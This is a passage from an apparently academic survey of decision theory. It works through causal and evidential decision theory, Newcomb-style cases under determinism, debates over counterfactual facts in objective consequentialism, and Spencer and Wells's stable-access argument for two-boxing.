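According to CDT, she should take Bet 1, whatever p is. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. So if she follows CDT, she takes a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. The evidential expected value of Bet 1 is −1 and that of Bet 2 is 1, so according to EDT she should take Bet 2.

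Ahmed words P so that CDT has this result. P is the full claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the *actual* world, determines that Suzie lowers her hand. Because P refers to the actual laws, its truth depends only on the state of the world on that day, which is the same in Lewis's nearest worlds as in ours. So if P is true and Suzie lowers her hand, P would still have been true if a small miracle had made her raise it, and she would have won $10. The causal calculation includes this $10, although she is certain that nobody will pay it.

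P resembles a prediction that Suzie will lower her hand, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem is sometimes wrong, so a two-boxer occasionally leaves with $1,001,000. Suzie can't win $10 unless the laws of nature fail. Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that we can't assign sensible utilities to inconsistent combinations of this kind, yet the reasoning behind two-boxing gives them a probability above zero. The expected value of either bet is then unclear.

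### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, try to repair causal decision theory (CDT) so that it gives Suzie good advice. They start with Simone, who can bet on a proposition H about the past. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if H is false. She is 99% confident in H, so the causal expected value of betting is about $9,900. But she also knows that H, together with the laws of nature, determines that she won't bet, so if she does bet, H is false and she loses $10.

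They accept that Simone would win a car if H is true and she were to bet. But she should ignore this when deciding, because she knows she could win only by breaking the laws of nature. Under their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, an agent first crosses out any combination of act and state that she is certain would violate the laws. For each act, she then rescales her credences over the states that remain, and works out causal expected value as usual. In Suzie's case this leaves one cell in each row:

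| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | crossed out | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | crossed out |

She should therefore take Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem nothing gets crossed out, so she should still take both boxes.

The theory separates two senses of having an option. In the first, Sandgren and Williamson accept that Simone is able to bet, in whatever sense matters for holding her responsible. In the second, her options are part of her view of the situation, because which outcomes she should consider depends on what she knows. Someone who believes in determinism but doesn't know what the past determines rules out none of her options, even though only one is in fact compatible with the past.

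It therefore matters how sure Suzie must be before crossing anything out. Suppose she is only 99% confident that P determines which bet she takes. If crossing out requires certainty, she should go back to Bet 1, even though she will very probably lose. If it requires only high confidence, the advice must change suddenly at some threshold. Sandgren and Williamson describe both versions and a third, in which she crosses out whatever she *knows* would break a law. They do not choose among the three.

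In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that causal decision theory can recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. A difficulty arises if the chooser is certain that the past and the laws of nature guarantee a correct prediction. She can then rule out the outcomes in which the predictor errs, which leaves $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

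### Is Suzie really making a decision?

Other causal decision theorists deny that CDT gives Suzie bad advice, because they don't think she faces a decision at all. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an agent in such a case can't consistently think both acts are open to her. But if determinism is true, his argument seems to apply to every decision anyone makes.

James Joyce has a more careful version, in which whether someone faces a real choice depends on how she frames her situation. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella normally considers two possibilities, that it will rain and that it won't, and she has a real choice relative to those. If she instead considered "it will rain and the laws determine that I take an umbrella", she would only be finding out what she was going to do. Suzie can't avoid the second kind of framing, because her winnings depend on what the past determines.

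Sandgren and Williamson object that caring about what the past determines shouldn't stop someone from having a decision to make. They give a case with three possible pasts, P, Q and R. P determines that the agent takes option B, while Q and R each determine that she takes option A.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Option B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is almost certain of Q and Ian is almost certain of R. On Joyce's view neither has a decision to make, so decision theory can't advise them. But it seems Ian should take A, which will very probably get him 200, and Barbara should take B, which gets her 100, whereas A would very probably lose her 100. This is persuasive, although the advice to Barbara is odd. She is almost certain the past has determined that she will take A, and if she follows the advice she will discover she was wrong.

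Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks causal decision theorists shouldn't be so quick to agree that Suzie should take Bet 2. He suspects the story about Billy misleads us in two ways. First, if P means only that the past causes Suzie to lower her hand, she can make P false by raising her hand, and causal decision theory then also recommends Bet 2. Second, Billy would presumably settle the bets by looking at her hand, so the payout would depend on what she does and not on the distant past.

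The word "actual" creates another problem. Schwarz imagines a choice between betting that everything is just as it actually is, which pays $1, and betting that it isn't, which would pay $10. The first bet can't lose. But if someone who takes it had taken the second, something would have been different from how it actually is, so she would apparently have won $10. CDT therefore seems to recommend betting against a logical truth. Schwarz thinks this happens because "everything is just as it actually is" expresses two propositions. One is trivially true, and the other is true only in a world exactly like this one. We find the first bet attractive because we have the trivial truth in mind, but we use the other proposition when we ask what would have happened. He thinks Ahmed's wording of P invites the same confusion.

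In Schwarz's own version of the case, which has no bookmaker, you strongly prefer that the world 10,000 years ago was in one of a certain set of states. These happen to be the states that, under the laws you believe in, lead to your lowering your hand now. You also enjoy raising your hand. Schwarz leans towards raising it, because lowering it would only be good news about the past and wouldn't bring about anything good. But his intuition isn't strong, and he tentatively thinks there may be no fact about what you should do, because the supposition that you act otherwise may be undefined in such cases.

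### Betting on the laws

Schwarz finds another of Ahmed's cases much harder for CDT. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, present it as a story about a scientist who is nearly certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true. She has to end her paper by endorsing L or denying it, and only wants to say something true. Obviously she should endorse it. But on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, denying L has at least as high a causal expected value, because whenever she would be right to endorse it, she would also be right to deny it. There are two cases:

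- She endorses L, and L is true. The nearest world where she denies it has the same past but a different present, so L is false there and her denial would have been correct.
- She denies L, but if she had endorsed it, L would have been true. The nearest world where she endorses it shares our past and obeys L. If our world obeyed L too, she would have endorsed it here as well. She didn't, so L is false and her denial is correct.

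If we hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, as Dorr does, endorsing L comes out better. But Williamson and Sandgren show that the same problem then arises for claims about the past. Suppose the scientist believes in determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a certain state. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, then by the same argument she may as well deny that the universe was ever in that state.

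They suggest two ways for a causal decision theorist to keep the laws fixed. The first uses Nolan's impossible worlds. The nearest world where the scientist denies L has both our past and our laws, and contains one small impossibility, her denial. The second treats her as making a claim about the actual world. Even if L would have been false had she acted differently, it would still have been true *of the actual world*. On either approach, the causal expected value of endorsing L equals her credence in L.

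Neither approach helps Suzie, and both make it harder to dismiss her case, since they keep P true whatever she does. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine them with Selective Causal Decision Theory. Suppose a physicist tells the scientist that if L is true, it determines that she won't endorse it. Her confidence in L hasn't changed, but now she can only be right by denying it, because endorsing L when it is true would break the laws.

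Fusco (2023) defends CDT against a related argument by Adam Elga, and emphasises that laws of nature can themselves act as predictors of what we do. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, defends a contextualist version of CDT, in which the counterfactuals that matter for a decision depend on the context.

### Kment's mixed rule

Kment thinks these cases show that, when judging what to choose, agents should hold fixed all the facts that their decisions don't causally affect, including the laws and, if there is no backwards causation, the past. He defines the *real value* of an option as the value of the outcome in possible worlds where the agent takes it and all these unaffected facts are as they actually are. If the unaffected facts rule the option out, there are no such worlds, and the option has no real value. An agent usually can't tell which options have a real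 value, so she should estimate each option's value on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

In practice, this gives a mixture of EDT and CDT. Let Det be the hypothesis that facts beyond the agent's influence determine whether she takes A. Then:

U(A) = w × EEV(A, given Det) + (1 − w) × CEV(A, given not-Det)

Here w is her credence in Det given that the unaffected facts allow A. Suzie is certain of Det, so she uses EDT and takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, an agent should take both boxes if she is certain that nothing determines her choice, and one box if she is certain that something does.

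Suppose someone is unsure whether determinism is true, is undecided between the boxes, and thinks the predictor is 99% reliable either way. Given Det, taking one box is better by 979,000, and given not-Det, taking both is better by 1,000. One-boxing is better overall if w is above about 0.1%, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.2% that her choice is determined. So the rule recommends two-boxing only to people who are almost certain that their choices are not determined. Many causal decision theorists will find this hard to accept.

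Another of Kment's examples should trouble evidential decision theorists. An agent wants to say something true about L, and there are three possibilities:

- 60%: L is true and determines that she denies it.
- 10%: L is true and determines that she asserts it.
- 30%: L is false and her choice is a matter of chance, with a probability of 1/7 that she asserts L.

She is 70% confident in L. Under Kment's rule, she evaluates asserting L only over the last two possibilities, where the probability that L is true is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. She evaluates denying L only over the first and third, where the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. Under the rule, she should therefore deny L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but people who deny L in this situation will be right only 30% of the time, compared with 70% for people who assert it.

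Kment takes no position on whether a person is free to do what the past has ruled out, but he thinks an option has an objective value only if the unaffected facts allow it. In a deterministic world without backwards causation, they allow only the option the agent actually takes. The doctor gave drug B, so drug C had no objective value, and it isn't true that she objectively ought to have given it, even though it would have cured her patient. A defender of actual value can avoid this conclusion by evaluating C at the nearest world where she gives it, even if that world doesn't match ours perfectly. But then C's value depends on there being a fact about what would have happened in that world.

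## Is there a fact about what the option not taken would have led to?

According to objective consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best consequences, counting everything that follows from it for the rest of history. Hájek starts with a problem in this wording. Suppose you could help an old lady across the street or go to the pub, and you help her. Going to the pub then has no consequences, because you didn't go. Helping her is the only option that has any, so its consequences are both the best and the worst.

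The obvious repair is to compare the actual value of the consequences that *would* follow if you took each option. This requires a true counterfactual about all later history for every option that anybody passes up. Hájek doubts that such truths exist, whether the world is chancy or deterministic.

### A coin that nobody tossed

Suppose you didn't go to the pub, and a man there kept a fair coin in his pocket that he would have tossed if you had gone. Hájek finds it laughable to claim either that the coin would have landed heads or that it would have landed tails, because it might have done either. On the similarity account, the coin lands heads in some of the nearest worlds where you go to the pub and tails in others, so neither counterfactual is true.

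Hájek thinks "the coin would have landed heads" and "the coin would have landed tails" are both false. Stalnaker thinks they are indeterminate. On his theory, exactly one world is nearest, but nothing settles which, and a counterfactual is true only if it is true whichever acceptable world we pick. "The coin would have landed heads or tails" meets this condition, but neither of the first two counterfactuals does. Other philosophers think one of those two is true but nobody can find out which.

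Suppose the coin would have been tossed to settle a bet that paid you $10 on heads and $4 on tails. The three views then differ about the actual value of the bet you didn't make:

| View | "It would have landed heads" | "It would have landed tails" | Actual value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hájek | false | false | none |
| Stalnaker | indeterminate | indeterminate | 10 or 4, with no fact about which |
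| Primitive facts | true or false, but unknowable | the opposite | 10 or 4, but unknowable |

If Hájek is right, both counterfactuals are false, so the formula for actual value makes the bet worth 0, which is less than the worse of its two outcomes. The formula for causal expected value has the same problem, since anyone who agreed with Hájek would give both counterfactuals zero credence. A causal decision theorist can avoid this by using counterfactuals about chances, such as "if you had bet, heads would have had a 50% chance".

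Both formulas work better on Stalnaker's view. The bet's actual value is indeterminate, but it is determinately either 10 or 4. Someone who gives equal credence to each can average them to get 7, the bet's causal expected value. The bet is also determinately better than a sure $3 and worse than a sure $11, since both comparisons hold however the coin would have landed, but there is no fact about whether it is better than a sure $5. It is less clear what it means to be 50% confident that the coin would have landed heads while being certain that there is no fact about it.

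### How far the effects spread

Indeterminate coin tosses are hard for a consequentialist to tolerate because a great deal depends on them, as Greaves explains in *Cluelessness*. If you stop to help the old lady, you slightly change the timing of both your journeys, and you delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. Your decision then affects everything that child does and who that child's descendants are. Hájek adds that each conception is plausibly another chance event, so nothing settles which children would have been born if you had gone to the pub.

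Greaves rejects the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's suggestion that these effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond, because the number of people whose identity depends on your choice grows with each generation. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad and independent of the others, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number. After 10,000 effects, each as large as the benefit to the old lady, the total will on average be about 80 times that benefit, for better or worse. So even if there is a fact about whether helping her led to a better world than going to the pub would have, Greaves concludes that we can't be much more than 50% confident either way.

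If there is no such fact, consequentialism has a worse problem, because almost every comparison between actions becomes indeterminate, even the one between giving money to Oxfam and going on a killing spree. Hájek thinks any theory with this result is absurd. His objection is fair, but it also applies to people who believe there *is* a fact, because on Greaves's reasoning they should give almost even odds that the killing spree would have led to the better world. So our certainty that giving to Oxfam is better can't be certainty about how the whole of history would have gone.

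Hájek's other example doesn't depend on the distant future. A psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that it will kill billions of people if the coin lands heads. It is false both that billions would die if he did this and that they would survive. If we judge the action only by what *would* happen, we therefore miss what is wrong with it. A consequentialist can reply that people would certainly be exposed to a terrible risk, which is bad. But exposure to a risk of death is less bad than death, so the consequentialist would still undervalue the harm.

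### Exactly when would you have arrived?

Even if determinism leaves nothing to chance, it fixes later history only from a complete state of the world, and "you go to the pub" doesn't describe one. You could have walked in 17 or 18 milliseconds after 6:03 and 24 seconds, and Hájek thinks there is no fact about which it would have been. He quotes a similar case from Hare's *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* (2011), in which the force of a spin determines whether a wheel lands on red or black. "If you had spun the wheel" doesn't specify a force, so according to Hare there is no fact about whether you would have got red.

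A consequentialist doesn't need to know the exact arrival time if every way of going to the pub would have turned out worse than helping. Hájek thinks this is too much to hope for. Arriving at one moment might lead to the birth of a series of saints and geniuses, while arriving a millisecond later might lead to the birth of a series of tyrants, so the possible histories in which the person goes to the pub range from far better than the actual one to far worse.

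Suppose, though, that there is a fact about what each exact arrival time would lead to. Philosophers have mostly worried that we couldn't know it, a problem they call cluelessness. Hájek thinks there is a further problem, which he calls clumsiness. Even if God told you that arriving at 17 milliseconds would bring about a wonderful future and arriving at 18 a terrible one, you couldn't act on the information, because nobody can control their arrival that precisely.

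The doctor in the first example is clueless but not clumsy, since she could give drug C if someone told her that it works. But nobody can decide to arrive at the seventeenth millisecond, so Hájek doubts that arriving then is an option.

This leaves the consequentialist with a dilemma about what she is evaluating. You can choose to go to the pub, but that option is not specific enough to determine a single history. Going at an exact millisecond, while moving your hands in an exact way, comes closer, but you can't choose to do that. Hájek argues that no level of detail in between avoids both problems. You might be able to choose which second you arrive in but not which tenth of a second, and even a tenth of a second leaves room for very different histories.

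The consequentialist's best reply is that control doesn't matter here. You helped the old lady at an exact millisecond you didn't choose, and helping her still had consequences. Similarly, the consequentialist might say, going to the pub was an option, and you would have done it in one exact way that you didn't choose either. This reply avoids the charge of clumsiness only if there is a fact about how you would have carried out an action you never performed.

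### Keeping the rest of the world the same

Greaves assumes determinism and says that if an act is described precisely enough, there is a fact about which possible world would result from it. Hájek objects that one person's movements are a tiny part of the world. What happens later also depends on everything else, including the weather, other people's journeys and any viruses in circulation, and a description of those movements leaves all of that open.

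Greaves could answer that we should imagine everything else as it actually was, as we do in a well-known example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline a bet on heads, and the coin is then tossed and lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet, because your bet wouldn't have affected the toss. If we can hold the toss fixed, perhaps we can also hold fixed almost everything that was happening elsewhere while you would have been walking to the pub.

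Hájek responds that any movement disturbs the electromagnetic field around it, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so your actions affect far more than we tend to think. He also argues that, under determinism, you could have gone to the pub only if there had been a small miracle or a different past, and either change could have happened in many ways with different results.

These responses are persuasive about the distant future, where tiny differences matter, but harder to accept for the bet. If a faint disturbance in the electromagnetic field can undermine "you would have won", it would also undermine most of the counterfactuals people rely on every day, including "drug C would have cured the patient" and "the windscreen would have been whole if she had paid". Hájek does think most counterfactuals are false, but he admits that this goes against common sense and tries not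 to rely on it in his case against consequentialism.

### Primitive facts about what would have happened

Some philosophers accept that nothing in the actual world settles how the untossed coin would have landed, and conclude that some further fact must settle it. On this view, for any supposition, exactly one complete world would have been actual if the supposition had been true, and nothing more basic explains why it is that world. H. Orri Stefánsson calls these facts "counterfacts". Hájek lists John Hawthorne, Sarah Moss and Moritz Schulz among their other defenders, and traces the idea to followers of the theologian Luis de Molina, who were mainly concerned with what people would freely choose.

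One argument for counterfacts compares them to facts about the future. Many people think that "this coin will land heads" can be true now, even though the toss is a matter of chance, as long as the coin does land heads. Of all the ways the future could go, one is the way it will go. Similarly, there would be one way things would have gone if a possibility that never came about had come about, and a counterfact would be a fact about that. If counterfacts exist, the only problem with "the coin would have landed heads" is that nobody is in a position to say it.

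Hájek replies that we can usually wait for an ordinary event to settle whether a prediction is true, but no event ever settles how an untossed coin would have landed. There would also have to be a vast number of counterfacts. There would even be one about what would have happened if something or other had been different, though that supposition seems far too vague to pick out one complete world. And since each counterfact could presumably have been otherwise, there would be further counterfacts about how it would have been, without end.

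Most philosophers also think that the truth of a counterfactual depends on the conversation, for example on how precise the speakers are being and what they are holding fixed. Each context would then need its own set of counterfacts. This is a problem for anyone who defines "better" using counterfactuals, because which of two actions was better would also depend on what the speakers had in mind. Hájek doubts that moral judgments depend on context at all, and doubts even more that they depend on it in the same way as counterfactuals do.

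Denying counterfacts also creates a problem. It seems reasonable to be 50% confident that the untossed coin would have landed heads if tossed. But if Hájek is right that this claim is false, we should be certain that it is false. He could reply that our 50% is really a judgment about the chance of heads given a toss. This is plausible for coins, but it means that people are systematically wrong about what they are confident in.

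### Regret

Khoo's *No fact of the middle* gives an argument against primitive facts that doesn't rely on their strangeness. Even if they existed, we wouldn't know them, so we wouldn't know whether regret was fitting in cases where we clearly do know that it is. Suppose a man turns down a free bet with a 99% chance of winning him a fortune, and nobody runs the lottery that would have settled it. It seems clear that he has something to regret. But if there were a primitive fact about how the lottery would have come out, it might be that he would have lost, in which case turning down the bet cost him nothing.

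Somebody who believes in primitive facts can distinguish regretting a decision from regretting how things turned out. The man knows he made a foolish decision, whatever the result of the lottery would have been, but he doesn't know whether he would be rich. This reply seems adequate for the example, but it makes the primitive facts less important, because what the man knows he should regret depends on the chances.

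Hare distinguishes two senses of the objective ought. In the first, you ought to do what an omniscient, rational being with the appropriate interests would want you to do. In the second, you ought to do what there is most reason to do. Hare argues that what you ought to do can differ between the two senses, though people usually treat them as the same because they imagine that somebody who knew everything would know which option would turn out best. If there is no fact about where the wheel would have stopped, an omniscient being doesn't know it either. Such a being would know the wheel's exact construction and the odds on each colour, and those facts may be the only reasons for or against spinning it.

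### Counting only the near future

Hájek notes that these problems also arise outside consequentialism. Most people who believe in moral duties think you may break a promise to prevent a disaster, and a virtuous surgeon has to consider whether an operation will help her patient. To the extent that these judgments depend on the long-term results of options nobody takes, they depend on the same doubtful facts. Hájek considers three possible solutions and thinks the first fails but the other two are promising.

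The first is to count only consequences that are fairly near and not too specific. If you help the old lady, she will be happier for the next few minutes. If you go to the pub, you will enjoy yourself for an hour or two. On a common-sense view, these claims are true regardless of exactly how you cross the street or when you arrive. We often know that such claims are true, so cluelessness and clumsiness are much less of a problem.

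Where the near-term counterfactuals are true, "better" is fully objective. It is a fact that drug C would have relieved the patient's pain that afternoon, whatever the doctor believed. But an option that is better for the afternoon may not be better overall, and a consequentialist who thinks suffering is equally bad whenever it occurs has no reason to stop counting after a few hours, even if doing so avoids difficult questions about the future. This approach doesn't help with the doomsday device, whose effects would be immediate.

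### Using objective chances

Hájek prefers to replace counterfactuals with chances. The objective value of an option is then an average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by the chance of each given that you take the option:

OEV(A) = Σ ch(O | A) × V(O)

Here ch(O | A) is the chance, at the time of the choice, of outcome O given A. If you never go to the pub, there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, but it is still a fact about the actual world that the chance of heads, given that you go, is one half. The formula also explains what is wrong with connecting the doomsday device, which in a world of eight billion people would kill four billion in expectation.

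The chance of an outcome is much less sensitive to small details than the outcome itself. How a coin lands depends on exactly how someone tosses it, but the chance of heads is about one half however they toss it, within reason. Hájek also mentions the Galton board, a vertical board where balls fall through rows of pegs that bounce them left and right. Nobody can predict where a single ball will land, but together the balls form a bell-shaped pile, and releasing them further to the left moves the whole pile left. He thinks the same is true of many actions. We can't say what a killing spree would lead to over the centuries, but we can be almost certain that it shifts the range of possible results for the worse compared with giving to Oxfam. Arriving somewhere a millisecond earlier or later has almost no effect on the chance of a future tyrant, so our clumsiness in timing our actions doesn't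 matter either.

Judging options by the chances at the time of choice is still largely objective, because which option has the higher value doesn't depend on what the agent believes, and she can be wrong about it. But it leaves out the ordinary sense in which an option can turn out to have been better. In Morgenbesser's example, suppose you declined a bet on heads at fair odds and the coin landed heads. Betting and not betting were equally good by the chances when you chose, but most of us would still say that betting would have been better.

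Determinism complicates this approach, because the complete state of the world then gives every outcome a chance of 0 or 1. Chances in between must be relative to a less detailed description, such as the ones physicists use in statistical mechanics. Hájek notes that several theories of chance allow this, and he doesn't choose among them. The choice could matter, because the level of detail can change which option is best. Suppose our description of the doctor's three drugs leaves out the chemical difference between A and C. Drug C then has a 50% chance of working and is worth 5, less than B. If we include the difference, C is certain to work, is worth 10, and is the best of the three. The ranking is objective only if something other than our own interests determines how much detail to include.

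### Using the agent's own probabilities

The third approach replaces chances with the agent's credences, or with the probabilities that her evidence supports. It needs no facts about untaken options, because she can have a credence about what will happen given that she goes to the pub, even if she doesn't go. Exact arrival times don't matter, since almost nobody thinks that arriving a millisecond later makes a future tyrant more likely.

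Greaves uses credences to answer the simple version of cluelessness. Suppose helping might lead to one unforeseeable future, E, and the pub to another, F. You have no more reason to expect this than to expect the reverse, so you should give both possibilities the same credence, r. The contribution to the difference in expected value between helping and the pub is then:

r × [V(E) − V(F)] + r × [V(F) − V(E)] = 0

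The unforeseeable effects don't affect the comparison, so which action is better depends on the benefit to the old lady. Hájek attributes to Greaves the claim that we never have any idea which of two actions is subjectively better, but Greaves raises this as a worry and rejects it for cases like this one.

Her solution relies on a principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. James Lenman, whose work started much of this debate, rejects the principle, and Hájek is sceptical about it even in simple cases. The principle's best-known problem is that the probabilities it gives can depend on how we divide the possibilities. If you know only that someone will take a book of a single colour from a shelf, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red and give red a probability of one half, or count all the colours and give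 red a much smaller probability. This seems less of a problem for E and F, because swapping the two actions leaves the evidence unchanged.

Greaves thinks there are harder cases, where the evidence does bear on the long-term effects but in conflicting ways that we can't weigh. She finds them especially pressing for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Hájek doubts that "cluelessness" is the right word here. If an agent's credences are too vague to rank her options, there is no fact about which has the higher expected value, so she can't be ignorant of it.

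How objective "better" is on this approach depends on whose probabilities we use. If any coherent set of credences will do, an option is better only relative to the agent's own credences, and someone with strange enough beliefs could be right to prefer the killing spree. Hájek therefore thinks that rational credences must fit the evidence, and in particular known chances. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will. With enough such constraints, there could be a correct answer to which option is better given the agent's evidence, even if she gets it wrong. But philosophers have worked out only a few of these constraints, and the answer would still concern what it was reasonable to do, as when the doctor gives drug B.

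The second and third approaches also disagree about Newcomb's problem. By the time the agent chooses, the money is either in the opaque box or not, so on the usual view of chance, the chance that it is there is 1 or 0, and is the same given either choice. Taking both boxes therefore has the higher objective value, by 1,000. Hájek's subjective formula uses credences conditional on the action, so it equals evidential expected value, which is 979,000 higher for taking one box. An agent who accepts both formulas knows that taking both boxes is objectively better, but the credences she is supposed to act on favour taking one.

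## If you know which option is best, can it be irrational to take it?

The doctor with three drugs was right not to give the best one, because she didn't know which it was. But the agent in Newcomb's problem knows that taking both boxes has the higher actual value, and according to EDT she should still take only one. Hájek's doubts about actual value don't help much here, because the boxes are already filled, which largely settles what each option would pay.

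### A moral version of Newcomb's problem

Many people can accept this result when only money is at stake. Schwarz, in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, makes it harder to accept by measuring the outcomes in moral value instead of dollars. Suppose the boxes hold doses of a life-saving medicine, with a thousand in the clear box and either a million or none in the opaque one. The agent is morally perfect, in the sense that she prefers one outcome to another exactly when it is morally better.

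Objectively, she ought to take both boxes, because that will save a thousand more people than taking one, whatever the predictor did. She knows this, and she wants only to do what is best. Yet according to EDT, it would be irrational for her to take both. Schwarz admits this isn't a contradiction, but he would prefer a decision theory on which it is never irrational for a morally perfect agent to do what she knows she morally ought to do.

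The conflict arises only because she knows which option is better but not how good either is. If she knew exactly what each would lead to, her choice would give her no further evidence about anything she cared about, and EDT would also recommend the better option. Schwarz takes this point from Lewis.

Schwarz also explains why an objective ought favours two boxes. Given all the facts, including that somebody won't take both boxes, we can still ask what *would* happen if she took them. It arguably makes no sense to ask what *will* happen if she takes them, because that kind of question is about what to infer from limited information, as in "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". So people who talk about what an agent objectively ought to do are already judging acts by what those acts would bring about. Schwarz thinks this includes most moral philosophers, not just consequentialists,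 because almost any sensible moral theory can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes, for example by counting a broken promise as a bad part of an outcome.

A commenter on Schwarz's post cites a 2013 paper by Wolpert and Benford, which traces the dispute over Newcomb's problem to different assumptions about how the choice and the prediction are connected. That is relevant to an agent who thinks she might be able to influence the prediction. But she wouldn't know that taking both boxes was better, as the agent in Schwarz's case does.

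A one-boxer can answer more directly that people who leave the thousand doses behind nearly always go home with a million. This is true, so the case by itself is unlikely to change anyone's mind. But the one-boxer still has to say that a person can be morally obliged to do something, know that she is, want only to do it, and be irrational if she does.

### Why Spencer and Wells reject causal dominance

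Spencer and Wells also think that an agent who knows what is objectively best should often do it, and they use this to argue for taking both boxes. They want a new argument because they reject the usual one, which relies on *causal dominance*, the principle that an agent should never choose an option if another would do better no matter how the facts she can't influence turn out. The extortionist in the car park isn't a counterexample to this principle, because the moviegoer can influence whether he breaks her windscreen. Spencer and Wells offer a different counterexample.

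An agent can press a white button or a black button, with either hand, and she gets whatever is in the box of the same colour. Yesterday a predictor guessed which button she would press, put $100 in the box of the other colour, and left the matching box empty. She also gets $5 for using her right hand. The predictor scanned only half of her brain, so he is right 90% of the time about people who use their right hand, but only 50% of the time about people who use their left.

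| | Money in the white box | Money in the black box | Average for people who choose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | $105 | $5 | $15 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Black, right hand | $5 | $105 | $15 |
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 | $50 |

Wherever the money is, she would get $5 more by pressing the same button with her right hand. Spencer and Wells think she should still use her left hand.

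This looks a lot like the reasoning that leads people to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells reply that the agent in that problem can plan to take both boxes, expect to do so, and still think that is the better option. In the button case, as soon as she expects to press white with her right hand, she thinks the money is in the black box. The right-handers also can't blame their poverty on bad luck, because everybody in the button case chooses from boxes holding the same total, whereas in Newcomb's problem the one-boxers are offered more money.

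An evidential decision theorist will probably feel that two-boxers who consider the left-hander rational have conceded the main point. The left-hander knows that she could have had $5 more by using her other hand, just as the one-boxer knows that she could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If that knowledge doesn't make the left-hander irrational, two-boxers need to explain why similar knowledge makes the one-boxer irrational.

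### When actual value can guide a choice

Their explanation is that a value is relevant to what an agent rationally ought to do only if it can guide her. They think actual value can guide her when there is an option she is in a position to know is best, and would still be in a position to know is best given that she chooses it. They call this *stable access*.

The second condition matters in a variant of the case with $0, $9 and $10. Four boxes are in a row. The two in the middle are clear and hold $9 each. The two on the ends are opaque, and one holds $10 while the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $10 on the far right if he expected the agent to take a box on the left, and on the far left if he expected her to take one on the right. She expects to take the clear box on the left, so she concludes, correctly, that the $10 is on the far right. But if she decides to take that box,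 she has reason to think that the predictor expected this and left it empty. Spencer and Wells think she should settle for $9, even though she knows where the $10 is.

So they accept that it can be irrational to take the option you know is best, if deciding to take it would undermine your knowledge. Newcomb's problem isn't like this. However sure the agent becomes that she will take both boxes, she can still see that doing so pays $1,000 more. Their argument is then:

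1. If an agent is stably in a position to know that one option has the highest actual value, she is rationally required to choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is stably in a position to know this about taking both boxes.
3. So she is rationally required to take both boxes.

The argument doesn't use expected value of either kind, so a one-boxer can't dismiss it as assuming CDT. She has to reject the first premise, and Noonan gives her one reason to do so in *Two-boxing is irrational*. He argues that once an agent thinks she will take both boxes, the only aim that could justify it is the counterfactual one of getting more than she would have got otherwise. He doesn't think this makes two-boxing rational. But the moviegoer who pays the extortionist has the same kind of aim. She ends up $10 poorer with the windscreen she already had, and the only reason to pay is that not paying would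 have turned out worse.

### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells apply the same test to causal expected value and conclude that it doesn't always determine what is rational either. In one of their examples, a firefighter works out the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors, then loses her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which scored 10. Everyone inside will die if she stops to recalculate. She should use the middle door, although she knows it doesn't have the highest causal expected value.

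A defender of CDT could say the theory is only meant for agents who can do sums instantly. Spencer and Wells therefore add a case in which the agent reasons perfectly. She can take box A, box B or an envelope holding $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, put there by a reliable predictor called the Frustrater. If he expected her to take A, he put all of it in B, and if he expected her to take B, he put all of it in A. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

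| | He expected A | He expected B | He expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

In every column the two boxes add up to $100. Whatever her credences are, therefore:

CEV(A) + CEV(B) = 100

CEV(envelope) = 40

The envelope never has the highest causal expected value, because its value is 40 and at least one box must have a value of 50 or more. It never has the highest actual value either, because one of the boxes always holds at least $50. Spencer and Wells still say that taking the envelope is the only rational choice. If she takes either box, she should expect to find it empty. With a perfect predictor, the evidential expected values are 0 for each box and 40 for the envelope, so the envelope is also the rational choice under EDT.

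They also describe a more ordinary version, in which a commuter can drive home by one of two highways or take a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which depends on the day. She thinks commuters are like-minded, so her picking a highway is a sign that everyone else has picked it too. It seems sensible to take the ferry, although she knows that one of the highways would get her home sooner.

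Under CDT, the right choice also depends on how many steps the decision has. Suppose the agent first decides whether to throw away the envelope, and picks a box only if she has thrown it away. Under CDT, she should then keep the envelope, because she can see that she would probably pick an empty box. Spencer and Wells think this doesn't defend CDT, since it is a different decision problem.

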